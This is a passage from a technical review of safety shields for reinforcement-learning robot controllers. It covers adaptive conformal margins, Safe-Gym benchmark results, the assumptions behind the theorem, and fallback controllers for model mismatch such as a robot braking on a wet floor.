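The margin is the same for every candidate, so it never changes their order. Suppose four candidates have predicted safety values of 0.30, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05 m, and the shield picks among the best three. A margin of 0.04 m changes nothing, a margin of 0.15 m leaves two choices, and a margin of 0.25 m leaves only the candidate with 0.30 m. At 0.5 m no candidate passes, and the shield takes that same candidate. A growing margin therefore only pushes the shield towards the action that the model rates best. If the model wrongly ranks swerving above braking, even an infinite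 margin leads to swerving. A larger Γ_t also doesn't make the shield step in earlier, because the quick check uses a fixed distance.

### The Safe-Gym experiments

The Safe-Gym benchmark simulates two robots, Point and Car, that drive to a goal, press buttons, push an object or drive in circles without hitting obstacles or leaving a safe area. For each episode, the researchers multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by factors between 0.3 and 1.7 in training, and either between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5 in testing. Three of the four tasks also had extra obstacles in testing. The researchers set δ to 2% and trained each method three times. Their full method combines the shield with a training penalty for actions that lead to high long-term costs. The six comparison methods had the advantage of receiving the true hidden parameters.

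The table shows end-of-training results for the method and for RCPO, the algorithm it builds on. The ranges cover versions with 5, 10, 20 and 50 candidate actions.

| Task | Steps with a violation, RCPO | Full method | Return, RCPO | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50% | 1.96–2.34% | 16.4 | 12.8–16.4 |
| Point, button | 1.69% | 1.58–2.43% | 9.0 | 7.3–8.7 |
| Point, push | 0.63% | 0.51–0.90% | 0.1 | 0.0–0.4 |
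| Point, circle | 2.47% | 1.38–2.16% | 30.8 | 26.8–30.0 |
| Car, goal | 2.23% | 1.84–2.65% | 15.6 | 13.2–15.7 |
| Car, button | 1.89% | 1.52–1.99% | 5.7 | 4.9–5.5 |
| Car, push | 0.60% | 0.50–0.86% | −0.1 | 0.0–0.2 |
| Car, circle | 1.58% | 1.28–1.88% | 11.8 | 11.1–11.6 |

These figures are mixed, although the paper describes the reductions in violations as consistent. The full method had fewer violations than RCPO in 19 of the 32 comparisons, and its violation rate was above 2% in nine. It did better in seven of the eight tasks with 50 candidates, but in only two with 20. The researchers attribute the lack of a pattern to random sampling and to large prediction errors, which can give a dangerous action a good score. Many of the differences could also be due to chance, since each method had only three training runs.

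The shield's contribution is also unclear. When the team used another base algorithm, PPO-Lag, violations in the Point circle task fell from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%, but the training penalty alone, at the same strength, lowered them to 2.2%.

In tests with unfamiliar physics, the full method combined high returns with few violations. Two of the other methods, CPO and Saute, also had few violations but earned lower returns. The function encoder seems to have helped, since its predictions on 200 episodes with unfamiliar physics were about as accurate as those of models given the true parameters.

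The quick check failed in 7% to 29% of steps. The paper calls this the rate at which the shield triggers, but it measures how often the full check ran, not how often the shield replaced an action. The full method increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%, or at most 1.8 s.

### What the theorem needs

The paper's theorem assumes that at each step the prediction error is at most Γ_t with probability at least 1 − δ. The long-run share of steps with a violation is then at most

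δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where ε̄ is the average probability that no action has a positive score. If some action does, a violation requires an error above Γ_t, which has probability at most δ. If none does, the proof assumes the worst. With δ = 2% and ε̄ = 10%, the bound is 11.8%.

Adaptive conformal inference provides only a long-run frequency of misses, while the theorem assumes coverage at every step. But the theorem's conclusion is also a long-run frequency, and a simple counting argument nearly recovers it. If the quick check is right, every violation happens at a step where either the error exceeded Γ_t or no action had a positive score. The violation rate is therefore at most the miss rate plus the share of steps without a safe action, which is δ + ε̄, or 12% in the example.

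The count is weak evidence about any single episode. The program restarts calibration in each episode and applies no conformal margin for the first 100 steps. Misses can also come in bursts, so the 20 violations that a 2% rate allows in 1,000 steps could all come from a single two-second collision.

The program also observes errors only for the actions the robot carries out, which are the right errors for counting misses. Choosing the highest-scoring actions favours optimistic predictions, but the resulting misses widen Γ_t until the miss rate returns to its target. However, Γ_t is not calibrated for actions the robot hasn't tried. After a long stretch of cruising, it may be far too small for the first hard braking. Conversely, if the model wrongly predicts that a sharp turn is dangerous, the shield can keep rejecting the turn indefinitely, because the robot never tries it and so never observes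 the error.

The paper acknowledges that guaranteeing ε̄ = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics. In practice, ε̄ also depends on how far ahead the shield looks. The researchers typically look one or two steps ahead because errors compound. Suppose the braking robot's quick check passes whenever the robot is more than 0.55 m from the wall, which is enough to rule out a violation within one step of 0.1 s. The robot may still be cruising at 2 m/s when it reaches 0.55 m. Full braking then takes it to 0.37 m after one step, which the shield accepts. One step later, even full braking takes it to 0.23 m, closer than the required 0.3 m, so no safe action is left. This happens even on a dry floor with a perfect model. The shield has to look ahead for at least as long as the robot needs to stop, which is half a second here.

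### Widening the margin

The simplest response to a mismatch alarm is a larger margin. *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that becomes more cautious when it measures local mismatch. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. The shield allowed a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, to learn in the real world with minimal human intervention.

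*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes the margin grow faster after a severe violation. A miss counts as 1 + βc, where c is the severity of the resulting violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets how much severity matters. With δ = 0.05, a step size of 0.01 and β = 10, one violation of severity 0.5 lowers the working level from 0.05 to below zero, which raises the margin to its maximum. Under the standard rule, that would take six misses in a row. In the simulated MountainCar task with a 10% target, violations fell from 6.0% of steps under the standard rule to 1.5%. But the extra correction comes only after a violation, when the robot on the wet floor is already too close to the wall.

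### When no action is left

A growing margin can rule out every action. When the robot is 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, the dry-floor model predicts that full braking will stop it 0.5 m from the wall, 0.2 m farther than required. If the margin grows from 0.1 to 0.25 m at that moment, no action satisfies the constraint. In a corridor 1 m wide, where the robot has to stay 0.3 m from both walls, a fixed margin above 0.2 m rules out every position, even the middle with the robot standing still.

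Planners with conformal margins often assume that the planning problem has a solution at every step. The guarantee in *When Environments Shift* (2026) holds under this assumption. Wu and colleagues make the same assumption, on the grounds that a recovery action such as emergency braking or hovering is available. That doesn't quite follow, because their constraint requires the action's predicted safety to exceed the margin, and braking can be safe in reality even when its predicted safety is too low.

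Some methods prove recursive feasibility, meaning that if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) ensures that the constraint for any future moment never becomes stricter during the run, so the rest of the first plan remains valid. *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (2023) calibrates its regions so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, another agent's position at a given moment lies in every region predicted for that moment at earlier steps. For linear systems, *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) drops the first action from the old plan and appends one from a known safe controller.

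An adaptive margin undermines the first of these arguments. If the margin grows during the run, the constraint for a future moment becomes stricter than it was when the robot made its plan.

### Refitting the model or restricting the actions

Refitting the model addresses the cause of the alarm, and the function encoder refits the model continuously. The braking robot's model would need only one weight, and a single braking step on a wet surface would be enough to correct it.

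However, old data can hide a change. If the program fits the weight to 90 dry braking steps and 10 wet ones, it gets 3.8 m/s² and predicts that the robot will stop within 0.53 m. In the Safe-Gym experiments, the hidden parameters stayed constant during each episode, so the results don't show how well the shield works when the robot reaches a puddle halfway through a run. The engineer also has to recompute the calibration errors after each refit.

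Kwon, Lamp and Feng apply the approach to a diabetes simulator in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield uses a blood-glucose predictor that adapts to each patient. They trained policies on one patient per group and tested them on nine others without retraining.

Restricting the robot's actions requires less knowledge of what has changed. Halving the speed from 2 to 1 m/s shortens the stopping distance on a wet surface from 1 m to 0.25 m, and a speed limit would also help if the cause were worn tyres. But the robot has to slow down while it still has room, and a permanent speed limit slows it needlessly if the alarm was false.

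### Handing over to a fallback

The remaining option is to replace the controller. The method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) switches from the task policy to a safe policy when a learned safety value, minus an adaptive margin, falls too low. After enough misses, the margin becomes infinite, which forces the switch. The researchers tested it on a simulated car that used camera images and had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as it could.

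| Policy | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed switching threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, δ = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, δ = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

The adaptive margin clearly improves on a fixed threshold, but both kinds of switching keep the car from reaching most of its goals. The safe policy comes from the same learned safety function whose errors cause the switch, and Huriot and colleagues state that their method doesn't certify this policy. This function also determines which steps count as unsafe, so the drop from 287 unsafe steps to 20 doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions.

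A fallback should not depend on the component that has failed. Sinha and colleagues work this out for vision-based control, including the aircraft that left the runway when rain disturbed its position estimates. They first define a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can remain safe indefinitely without the vision network. For a drone, this could be standing on suitable ground. At every step, the controller then does the following:

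1. Compute a normal plan that uses the network's estimates, and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set using only the other sensors.
2. Require both plans to start with the same action, and carry out that action.
3. If the alarm sounds, follow the rest of the stored fallback plan. Otherwise, plan again.

Because the first action is shared, the robot has already begun a valid fallback plan when the alarm sounds. If there is no alarm, the rest of that plan plus one more step inside the recovery set is a valid fallback plan for the next round. The planning problem therefore stays solvable as long as the network's errors stay within their assumed limit.

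In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. It slowed down until it found a plan that would get it to the far side even if its vision failed, and then crossed. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing path only after vision failed, landed the drone on the road.

The aircraft's fallback is to brake to a stop, which requires only its speed sensor. The team calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others in varied weather. With the permitted risk set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. False alarms were close to zero even with the permitted risk set at 5%.

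This design protects against failed vision but not failed brakes, because it computes the fallback plan from a known dynamics model with bounded disturbances. For the robot to stop in time on a wet floor, the engineer has to compute the fallback with the weakest braking considered possible. If that is 2 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s has to start braking 1.3 m from the wall instead of 0.8 m. The robot can still use the dry-floor model for its normal plan, provided that a wet stop remains possible after each action. This fallback would still fail on ice that allows only 1 m/s².

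A stored fallback also solves the problem of the growing margin. An engineer can apply an adaptive margin to the normal plan alone and leave the fallback's limits fixed. If the margin then rules out every normal action, the robot follows the plan it stored one step earlier. In some of their simulations, Sinha and colleagues also triggered the fallback whenever the planner found no solution, because the recovery set didn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions.

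Their framework cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a false alarm ends the run. Resuming automatically would require evidence that the model fits again, and a stationary robot produces none. To collect it, the robot would first have to drive off slowly and do a short brake test.
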